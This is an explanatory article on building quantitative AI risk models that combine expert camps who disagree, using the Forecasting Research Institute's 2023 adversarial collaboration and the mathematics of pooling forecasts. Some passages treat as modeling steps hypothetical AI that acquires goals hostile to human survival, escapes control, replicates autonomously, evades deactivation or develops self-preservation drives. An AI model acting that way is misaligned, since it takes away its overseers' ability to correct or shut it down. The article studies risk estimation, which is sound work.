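# How quantitative AI risk models can represent expert camps that still disagree

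## What is left to model when two camps of experts still disagree about AI risk?

A quantitative AI risk model breaks a harm from artificial intelligence into steps, gives each step a probability or a quantity, and combines them into an overall risk. The harm might be a costly cyberattack or, in the case that divides experts most, the end of human civilization. Engineers have long built similar models for power plants and aircraft, where they can count past failures of pumps and valves. AI risk modelers have no past catastrophes to count, so they have to ask experts for many of their numbers. Some experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at tens of percent, others at a fraction of one percent. People who assess earthquake hazard at nuclear plants have faced lasting expert disagreements since the 1980s, so their practice is a useful comparison.

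### A chain of conditional probabilities

Take the harm to be an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 from which humanity never recovers. A simple model might have four steps: (A) people build AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive work, (B) that AI acquires goals that conflict with human survival, (C) people fail to stop it, and (D) it destroys humanity or civilization for good. Each step gets a conditional probability, meaning its probability given that the earlier steps occurred, and the overall risk is the product:

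P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Each number in the product is a parameter, conditional on any earlier steps having happened. An AI that has already escaped human control is probably much better placed to complete step D than AI systems in general, so a modeler who forgets this condition will multiply numbers that are too small. A fuller model would add other chains, such as one for people who deliberately misuse AI, and would avoid counting the same catastrophe twice.

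The calculation includes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that the model treats as a property of the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including about which model is right. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates the difference with a die. You know that one side has a star and two don't, but you know nothing about the other three. The uncertainty about how the die will land is aleatory. The uncertainty about the three unknown sides is epistemic, and it leaves the chance of rolling a star anywhere between 1/6 and 4/6. Inspecting those sides would narrow that range to a single value, but the roll would be as random as before.

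CSET argues that ignorance is the dominant form of uncertainty in AI risk, and recommends techniques that replace a single probability with two values, "Belief" and "Plausibility" (1/6 and 4/6 in the die example). The example helps in interpreting expert estimates even without those techniques. Two experts who give 20% and 0.12% for the same catastrophe mostly disagree about what neither of them knows, which corresponds to the unseen sides of the die. Evidence or argument could in principle bring their estimates closer together.

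### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested how much argument can reduce this disagreement. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records at predicting world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert ended with a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%.

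Some readers blamed the format, suggesting that the superforecasters might never have met the serious arguments or that the participants might not have talked enough. So the Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find and test the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version titled *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

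The study had 22 participants in two camps of eleven. For the skeptical camp, the organizers picked nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained themselves well. For the concerned camp, they looked for people likely to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI. Because the organizers chose the camps for their disagreement, the gap between them describes these 22 people and is not an estimate of how AI experts in general are divided.

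Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online, and held one-on-one video calls with a member of the other camp every two weeks. The skeptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

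| | Skeptical camp | Concerned camp |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but that shift overstates the arguments' effect. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Among the skeptics, the median rose while the mean fell.

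Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. In a final survey, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each camp for the best arguments on both sides, and the two sets of answers mostly matched. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one omission. When the skeptics summarized the concerned case, they left out the concerned participants' argument that human survival requires many things to go right. That argument may be the most important one on the list for a modeler, for reasons given below.

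It is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without the two sides converging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when participants in such projects were asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, roughly 34% answered yes, 24% no and 41% "complicated".

### The search for a crux

Camps that could not agree on the risk might still agree on what would settle the matter. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for cruxes, which were questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would shift someone's forecast of catastrophe. The participants and organizers suggested about 250, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and slower ones on four, although one of the four had a deadline of 2070. For each question, they gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes".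 Rosenberg and colleagues then paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much learning the answer to each question would, on average, narrow or widen the pair's disagreement.

The best crux anyone found was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". In the median pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael's estimate drops to 19.4% and the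 gap shrinks to about 19. Blake thought a yes 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Weighting the two outcomes by a compromise between those figures gives an expected gap of 21.48 points on the report's logarithmic measure of disagreement, or about 21.7 as a plain weighted average. By either calculation, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%.

Most of that 5% comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and the concerned camp lowers its forecast slightly. A yes would raise the skeptics' median forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance.

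Skeptics cannot coherently expect any near-term question to change their estimates much, because a coherent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot think it more than 10% likely that she will soon be at 1% or above. This holds whether or not her current estimate is correct.

The answers to other questions would push the camps further apart. One question was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs. Each camp's most informative near-term question was whether a different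 set of people, whom that camp already trusted, would change their minds.

### Where the camps came closer

The two camps gave similar forecasts on some long-run questions. The skeptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the concerned camp gave 88%. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned camp 40%.

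The two camps distributed that risk very differently over time. The median estimate for the period before 2100 was 35% in the concerned camp and 7.6% among the skeptics. For 2100 to 2200 the medians were 3% and 12%, and for the eight centuries after that they were 1% and 20%. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods don't add up to their median for the total, which can happen because each median is calculated separately.) The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median skeptic expected this in 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen.

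Timing is a large part of the dispute, but the wider set of outcomes also explains some of the agreement about the year 3000, because the skeptics found a ruined or miserable civilization much more plausible than a dead one. When asked about AI killing more than 60% of people before 2100, the skeptics said 1% and the concerned camp said 32%, which is closer than on existential catastrophe but still far apart. Agreement about the year 3000 is therefore of little help to a risk model that runs to 2100, as a model meant to inform present policy might well do.

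### The disagreement in 2026

Estimates of AI risk still differ widely, even though AI has advanced enormously since the spring of 2023. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a milder event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. According to its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The figure was 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster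 progress is more dangerous, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

These experts are a different group from the concerned camp of 2023. They include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, and the Institute did not select them for being worried. So the panel doesn't measure whether that camp has changed its views, and a median doesn't show how widely estimates vary. The panel does show that an estimate like Irving's is far from the middle of expert opinion.

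The panel's experts and superforecasters hardly disagree about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave a median 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100. AGI there means AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a comparable cost. If it does arrive, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, even though superforecasters made up most of the skeptical camp in 2023. This agreement is limited progress, because the 2023 camps also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, yet they differed by a factor of more than a hundred on what would follow.

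Experts' opinions about policy are a poor guide to which camp they are in. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey where more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers could favor this even if they thought the risk was quite low. Several skeptics in the 2023 study thought their own forecasts were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

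### Scatter, peaks and the shape of the model

If a hundred engineers guess the strength of a beam, their guesses cluster around a central value and thin out on both sides, so the center is a reasonable summary of what they collectively think. In a two-peaked split, the estimates instead form two clusters with few or none in between, and the center can fall where hardly any expert's estimate lies. The midpoint of the 2023 camps' final medians, for example, is about 10%, which is five times the highest skeptical forecast and half the concerned median.

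We can't tell from the 2023 study whether expert opinion on AI has two peaks, because the organizers recruited from the two ends. Even so, the final estimates of the most worried skeptic (2%) and the least worried concerned participant (2.4%) were close. Better evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

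The finding is suggestive, but only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers. The correlated answers also don't prove that experts form two separate camps, because experts spread evenly from calm to alarmed would produce the same correlations. Field does show that the beliefs tend to go together, so someone who rejects one step of the argument for concern will probably reject several.

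Packages matter because the probabilities in a chain multiply. Suppose both camps accept the four-step model and disagree only about its parameters. For step A, we can use as a stand-in each camp's median forecast for powerful AI by 2100, which is 88% for the concerned camp and 90% for the skeptics. The numbers for the other steps are invented. If the concerned camp gives each of the three later steps a probability of 61%, its overall risk is 0.88 × 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61, or 20%. If the skeptics give each of them 11%, their overall risk is 0.12%. A difference of five and a half times at each of these three steps is therefore enough to produce the roughly 170-fold difference between the camps' final forecasts.

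When experts disagree over structure, they reject each other's diagram. In the final survey of the 2023 study, a participant with the alias Yael summed up the skeptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and the concerned case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". An outcome is conjunctive if it needs several things all to happen. Skeptics think many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, so we survive if any one of them doesn't happen, while the concerned camp thinks many things must go right for us to survive, so one failure is fatal. Suppose both diagrams have four independent steps, each with an even chance. The skeptics' diagram then gives an extinction risk of 0.5 to the fourth power, about 6%, and the concerned diagram gives 1 minus that, about 94%.

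Mathematically, either camp can express its total in the other's diagram if it chooses the conditional probabilities carefully enough, so one can object that the choice of diagram is only bookkeeping. It is much less clear that people can do this in practice. An expert who fills in a diagram she thinks is misguided has to translate her whole view into someone else's categories, and the numbers she writes down may not reflect what she believes.

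Other signs suggest that the 2023 dispute was about more than parameter values. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would affect the risk. Ten participants said that it would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as evidence that people can control very powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. Participants within each camp disagreed about the direction of this relationship in the model, so even a separate diagram for each camp would be a simplification. The camps also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics tended to distrust as a way of forecasting anything.

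A modeler with a set of answers from each camp has four options. She can pool the answers, using a formula such as an average to combine the camps' probabilities into one. She can branch the model, running all of it once with the skeptics' structure and parameters and once with the concerned camp's. She can weight the branches, assigning each a probability and combining their results in that proportion. Or she can report the two results separately.

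## What happens when the camps' probabilities are pooled into one number?

The simplest pooling formula is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average. If the camps give probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the modeler gives them weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to one, then

linear pool = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average: the modeler raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one. For a yes-or-no event it is easier to work in odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

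pooled odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the odds.

The final medians from the 2023 adversarial collaboration were 20% and 0.12%. If each camp gets a weight of one half, the linear pool is about 10.1%. The logarithmic pool can be calculated from the odds, which are 0.25 for 20% and about 0.0012 for 0.12%. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.7%. The linear pool is therefore about six times the logarithmic pool, although both use the same forecasts and weights.

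It is easiest to see why by changing one forecast at a time:

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned 20%, skeptics 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Concerned 20%, skeptics 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.54% |
| Concerned 40%, skeptics 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

The linear pool stays at roughly half the concerned camp's probability even if the skeptics lower theirs, because their 0.12% already adds almost nothing to the sum. The logarithmic pool responds to proportional changes, so a tenfold cut in the skeptics' forecast reduces it about threefold.

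A forecast near zero can therefore greatly lower the logarithmic pool, and a forecast of exactly zero makes the whole pool zero. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, a standard review of the subject, called such zeros vetoes. In the 2023 study, the lowest skeptical forecast was one in a billion at the start and one in a million at the end. If one of the 22 participants makes that change, the logarithmic pool of all 22 rises by more than a third, while the linear pool rises by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Yet forecasters probably can't tell one in a billion from one in a million on this question.

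Neither formula is neutral, even when the camps have equal weights. The linear pool would match the logarithmic pool's 1.7% if the concerned camp had only 8% of the weight, and the logarithmic pool would match the linear pool's 10.1% if that camp had 85%.

Using the median, the middle forecast when all are in order, doesn't settle how to pool the camps. The median of only two numbers is their average. For all 22 participants, the median is 2.2%, halfway between the forecasts of the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned camp. People like medians because a few extreme forecasts can't move them much, but with two equal camps, the median depends entirely on the two forecasts nearest the gap between them. If the organizers had recruited twice as many skeptics, the median would have been a skeptic's forecast.

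### What each formula preserves

One way to choose between formulas is to set general requirements, or axioms, and see which formulas meet them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) does this for the main candidates.

A pooling method satisfies marginalization if it gives the same result whether the modeler merges outcomes before or after pooling. Suppose the concerned camp divides its 20% into 19% for extinction and 1% for unrecoverable collapse, while the skeptics divide their 0.12% into 0.02% for extinction and 0.10% for collapse. (These splits are invented.) The linear pools for the two outcomes still add up to 10.1%. But if the modeler applies the logarithmic pool to extinction, collapse and neither, the total for catastrophe is 1.0% instead of 1.7%. Splitting catastrophe into two outcomes therefore lowers the pooled risk by about 40%, even though each camp's total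 is unchanged.

Dietrich and List cite a theorem about pooling formulas that return the experts' own view when they all agree, and that base the pooled probability of an event only on the experts' probabilities for that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only formulas that do both.

The logarithmic pool has a different virtue, external Bayesianity, which means that pooling and then updating on new evidence gives the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose some news is four times likelier if a catastrophe is on its way than if it isn't, and both camps accept that figure. The concerned camp moves from 20% to 50% and the skeptics from 0.12% to 0.48%. The logarithmic pool of the new forecasts is 6.5%, and updating the old pool of 1.7% also gives 6.5%. With the linear pool, the result is 25% if the camps update first and 31% if the modeler pools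 first. As Dietrich and List point out, this would let someone influence the group's opinion by choosing when to release a piece of information. (The two linear figures would agree if the modeler also shifted weight toward the camp whose forecast had made the news more likely, but then the weights would no longer be fixed.)

External Bayesianity applies only if both camps accept the figure. The 2023 participants often disagreed about how strong a piece of evidence would be, and sometimes about whether it should raise or lower the probability. The property is therefore a weaker argument for the logarithmic pool here than it would be among experts who interpret evidence the same way.

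Marginalization and respect for unanimity together lead to the linear pool, which is externally Bayesian only if one person has all the weight. Genest proved a theorem of this kind, in which only a rule that ignores every opinion but one satisfies two appealing axioms of group rationality.

Other requirements fail under more pooling methods. If every expert thinks two events are independent, we might want the pooled probabilities to keep them independent, especially in a model that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. Dietrich and List report that no linear or logarithmic pool does this in general unless it follows a single expert. A linear pool fails because learning that one step of the catastrophe has happened makes the concerned camp more credible, which makes the next step look likelier, even though neither camp sees any connection between the steps. Dietrich and List doubt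 that every such independence is worth keeping, since some are numerical coincidences that give no information about causes.

An expert can also distort the pooled number by misreporting her beliefs, as when a skeptic who wants a lower number reports a lower forecast than she believes. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) shows that, except in trivial cases, experts can manipulate any pooling rule that preserves consensus and doesn't simply follow one person. In a linear pool of 22 people with equal weights, one person can move the result by at most about 4.5 percentage points, but a logarithmic pool has no such limit.

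Modelers can still pool probabilities despite these theorems, but they can't defend a formula by calling it the reasonable one. They have to explain why the property it keeps matters more for the problem at hand than the one it loses.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The right formula also depends on why the experts differ. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) works out several cases, including one about loan defaults. In it, two experts start out treating every default rate for a certain kind of loan as equally likely, and each then sees two loans default. By the standard formula, each now gives the next loan a 75% chance of defaulting. If they saw the same two loans, the combined forecast should stay at 75%. If they saw different loans, they have seen four defaults between them, and the combined forecast should rise to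 83%, higher than either expert's own.

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1, commonly by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a formula of this kind with one adjustable parameter. The formula did better than several widely used alternatives in tests on forecasts of geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people.

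Extremizing can produce almost any probability of AI catastrophe, depending on the point from which extremity is measured. Squaring the pooled odds pushes the probability away from one half, from 1.7% down to 0.03%, a quarter of the skeptics' own median. Lichtendahl and colleagues instead measure extremity from the base rate that everyone had in mind before seeing any evidence. Where it rains on one day in ten, they note, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to one half. If both camps had started from a base rate of 0.1%, both would since have moved upward, and the same correction would raise the pool to 23%, above the concerned camp's median. No one knows a shared base rate for AI catastrophe, and it isn't clear that the camps ever had one.

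The camps share a lot of information after their eight weeks of argument. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can even reverse it. For experts who have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, Dietrich and List favor the logarithmic pool. They think the linear pool can be defended as a fair procedure, but not as a good use of evidence. Their reasoning is probably the best argument for the 1.7% figure.

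The best argument for 10.1% comes from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay. It describes several experts, one of whom has roughly the right model while the others add nothing useful. If we can't tell which one is right, we should average their probabilities. If each camp is equally likely to be right, then by the ordinary rules of probability the chance of catastrophe is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or about 10.1%. A decision-maker who accepts these assumptions should not use 1.7%.

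In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected with the example of a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and one person says one in ten. The linear pool is about 1%, which would lead anyone who trusted it to buy many tickets. Another reader answered with the example of a virus. Nine people look only at the length of a genetic sequence and put the chance of catching a virus that contains it at one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same in both examples, but the outlier's estimate is foolish for the lottery and the only one worth considering for the virus.

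A third reader simulated conditions that favor the logarithmic pool, in which experts watch the same evidence build up but stop at different times. Those who stop later tend to know more and have more extreme forecasts, so a formula that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. This would be a good model of the dispute if the skeptics' low numbers came from knowledge that the concerned camp lacked, but nothing in the 2023 study suggests that they did.

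### Why forecasters like averages

The strongest case for pooling is empirical. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed a large body of research and concluded that combining forecasts can make them substantially more accurate and that simple methods often work about as well as complicated ones. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that the equal-weight average, which Clemen and Robert Winkler had studied in 1986, was still the most popular method decades later. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, start from the finding that combined predictions often beat a single judge's, and divide the possible gains into less bias (error that leans consistently one way), less noise (random error) and better use of information.

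The evidence favors the median and the logarithmic pool over the linear pool, at least for ordinary forecasting questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares the mean and the median of the first thirty forecasts on questions from forecasting tournaments, and the median generally did better. Two readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* pointed out that medians and averaged log odds have also beaten averaged probabilities on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

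There is also a practical argument for pooling. A cost-benefit analysis needs a single probability to multiply by the loss, and a regulator with a numerical safety limit needs an estimate to compare with it. A government that refuses to pool will still spend some amount on prevention, and that amount will make sense only at some probabilities of catastrophe. It is arguably better to choose the probability openly than to leave it implicit in a budget.

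### Do two camps make a crowd?

It's doubtful how much of the evidence that averaging improves accuracy applies to the two camps, partly because the benefit appears over many questions. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, the concerned camp's 20% scores 0.04, the skeptics score almost 0, and the linear pool scores 0.01. If there is a catastrophe, the scores are 0.64, 0.998 and 0.81. In both cases the pool beats the average of the camps' scores, which is mathematically guaranteed, but loses to one of the camps, because it always lies between them. A pool can beat everyone only over multiple questions, because different people will be closest on different ones.

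Averaging works by canceling errors, but shared errors don't cancel, even over many questions. If the errors of any two members of an eleven-person camp have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the eleven forecasts reduces random error only about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reviews research in which correlated errors made crowds less accurate, and in which just seeing other people's predictions could reduce the diversity of opinion and worsen the average. The 2023 participants saw each other's forecasts and arguments for two months. This exchange was the point of the study and surely the right way to understand the dispute, but it is a poor way to obtain independent errors.

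Adding more people does not always help either. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of human and AI predictions about business ventures, combining evaluators' predictions rarely beat the best individual evaluator, and adding weaker evaluators often made the results worse.

There is some direct evidence that both sides make the same errors. The Forecasting Research Institute has checked 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. But the Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and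 Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier case. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI performance on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI experts and superforecasters both forecast scores that were too low, and the actual scores were far into the upper tails of their distributions.

When every forecast is too low, each of these pools is too low as well, since none of them can exceed the highest forecast. Someone could underestimate AI's progress on tests and still be right that it won't kill everyone, but the record gives less reason to expect the two groups' mistakes to offset each other.

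A deeper problem is that the camps seem to have started from different assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely from the outset. The concerned camp started from what has often happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. Each camp already had the information behind the other's starting point.

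In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) assume that everyone starts with the same prior (the probabilities held before seeing any evidence) and then learns different true facts. Under these and some further assumptions, the logarithmic pool can give exactly the answer that someone with all the facts would reach. It then makes sense for one person's zero to force the pooled probability to zero, because that person has learned something that rules the outcome out. But they also quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought that pooling makes sense as an indirect way to exchange information, "but not if we are talking about 'innate' differences in priors". The 2023 camps exchanged their information directly, at length, and what remained looks a lot like a difference in priors. A similar problem arises if the camps reject each other's diagrams, because an average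 of their totals doesn't describe a world that either camp believes in.

Forecasting sites can choose a pooling formula, and tune its parameters, by checking which one did best on past questions. Nobody can do that for existential catastrophe, and even waiting until 2100 would barely help. If humanity is fine at the end of the century, that outcome will have had a 98.3% chance under a forecast of 1.7% and an 89.9% chance under a forecast of 10.1%. This favors the lower forecast by a ratio of just 1.09 to 1.

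### What a single number conceals

A pooled 10.1% could come from two camps at 20% and 0.12%, or from 22 people who all think the risk is about 10%. If everyone agrees on the size of the risk, the remaining question for decision-makers is how to reduce it. With two camps, finding out which is right would either roughly double the estimate or cut it more than eightyfold, so research that could settle the dispute might be very valuable.

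It is also quite possible that no participant held either pooled figure as their own estimate, although the camps' published ranges leave room for someone who put the risk at 10.1% or 1.7%. If an official asks why the risk is 10.1%, the modeler can explain the arithmetic, but perhaps no expert could give reasons for the figure.

Changes in a pooled number are just as hard to interpret. From the start to the end of the 2023 study, the linear pool of the camps' medians fell by a fifth, from 12.6% to 10.1%, while the logarithmic pool fell by a twentieth, from 1.8% to 1.7%. Someone who saw only the linear pool might conclude that the experts had become noticeably less worried, even though the skeptics' median had risen slightly.

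## Should the camps be combined step by step or kept as whole branches?

A modeler who decides to average the camps' forecasts must also decide when to average them. She can average the camps' probabilities at each step and run the model once, or run the model separately for each camp and average the results. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that the concerned camp gives each step a probability of 0.6 while the skeptics give each 0.1. Averaging at each step gives 0.35 per step, and 0.35 cubed is about 4.3%. Running the model separately gives 21.6% for the concerned camp and 0.1% for the skeptics, which average to about 10.9%. The second answer is about two and a half times the first, even though both use the same forecasts, formula and equal weights.

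### One coin or three

Averaging each step is equivalent to tossing a coin at every step to decide which camp to believe there. Three tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, and only two of them follow one camp on every step. The other six mix the camps' views, as would a forecaster who is alarmed about the first two steps and relaxed about the last (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3.6%). The 4.3% is the average over all eight outcomes, so three quarters of the weight goes to positions that neither camp holds. With ten steps, that share would be 99.8%.

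Averaging the camps' finished results is equivalent to tossing a coin once to choose which camp's estimates to use for the whole chain. This preserves the correlation among a camp's beliefs, because the camp that is higher on one step is higher on the others too. In a two-step chain where one camp puts each step at 60% and the other puts each at 10%, the finished results are 36% and 1%, which average 18.5%. Averaging at each step loses the correlation and gives 35% × 35%, or about 12%.

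Averaging the camps' estimates step by step can also overstate the risk. If one camp gives two steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.6, both put the overall risk at 6%. Averaging each step and then multiplying the averages gives about 12%, twice the figure both camps agree on.

Even the level of detail in the diagram changes the answer. Suppose the modeler divides each of the three original steps in two, and the camps' totals stay at 21.6% and 0.1%. The concerned camp then gives each half-step a probability of about 0.77, the skeptics give it about 0.32, and averaging the inputs gives a total of 2.6% instead of 4.3%. A modeler who averages inputs can therefore lower the estimated risk just by drawing a finer diagram.

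Averaging step by step can also give 10.9%, but only if the camps' weights are updated after each step. The concerned camp thought the first step six times likelier than the other camp did, so if that step happens, the concerned camp's weight rises from 50% to 86%. If the second step also happens, it rises to 97%. The averaged probabilities are then 0.35, 0.53 and 0.59, and their product is the same 10.9% (before rounding).

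It can make sense to choose between the camps separately at each step. If one step depends on computer chips and another on vaccines, knowing which camp is right about chips may tell us nothing about which is right about vaccines. A combination of views that nobody holds could also be true. For example, the skeptics might be wrong about whether AI will acquire dangerous goals but right that people would stop it. Averaging whole results gives that possibility no weight, which is also a strong assumption. A modeler who gives equal weight to one camp being right throughout and to each step being a separate question would get an estimate of 7.6%.

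Field's finding that beliefs about AI risk tend to go together gives some support to keeping the camps as whole branches. But this is evidence about what people believe, and the facts may not go together in the same way.

### Alternative pathways

In a simple chain, geometric means give the same result whether the modeler combines the camps at each step or at the end, because multiplying and taking roots can be done in either order. If one camp assigns 0.6 to each of three steps and the other assigns 0.1, the geometric mean for each step is about 0.245, and its cube is 1.5%. The geometric mean of the camps' final results, 21.6% and 0.1%, is also 1.5%. This works only for geometric means of the probabilities themselves. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds instead, and gives 2.4% when applied to the steps and 1.6% when applied to the final results.

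Most serious models also contain OR gates, points where any one of several pathways is enough. A burglar can get in by the door or the window, and a hacker by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in a website. If the pathways are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 minus the probability that all of them fail. Here are the same two camps, with 0.6 and 0.1 for each of three steps or pathways:

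| | Three steps, all necessary | Three pathways, any one sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned camp's result | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| Skeptics' result | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Arithmetic mean of inputs | 4.3% | 72.5% |
| Arithmetic mean of results | 10.9% | 60.4% |
| Geometric mean of inputs | 1.5% | 57.0% |
| Geometric mean of results | 1.5% | 50.4% |

With OR gates, the geometric mean no longer gives the same answer for inputs as for final results, and averaging the inputs now makes the risk too high. If the concerned camp is right, several pathways tend to be open at once, and the extra ones add little to the risk. A separate coin toss for each pathway spreads the open ones across more cases, so at least one is open more often. In a model with both kinds of gate, the modeler can't easily tell whether step-by-step averaging will overstate or understate the risk without doing the calculation both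 ways.

### One expert at a time

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has published a method that keeps each expert's beliefs together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The method treats risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to succeed, and how much harm it does. For deliberate misuse, it splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year.

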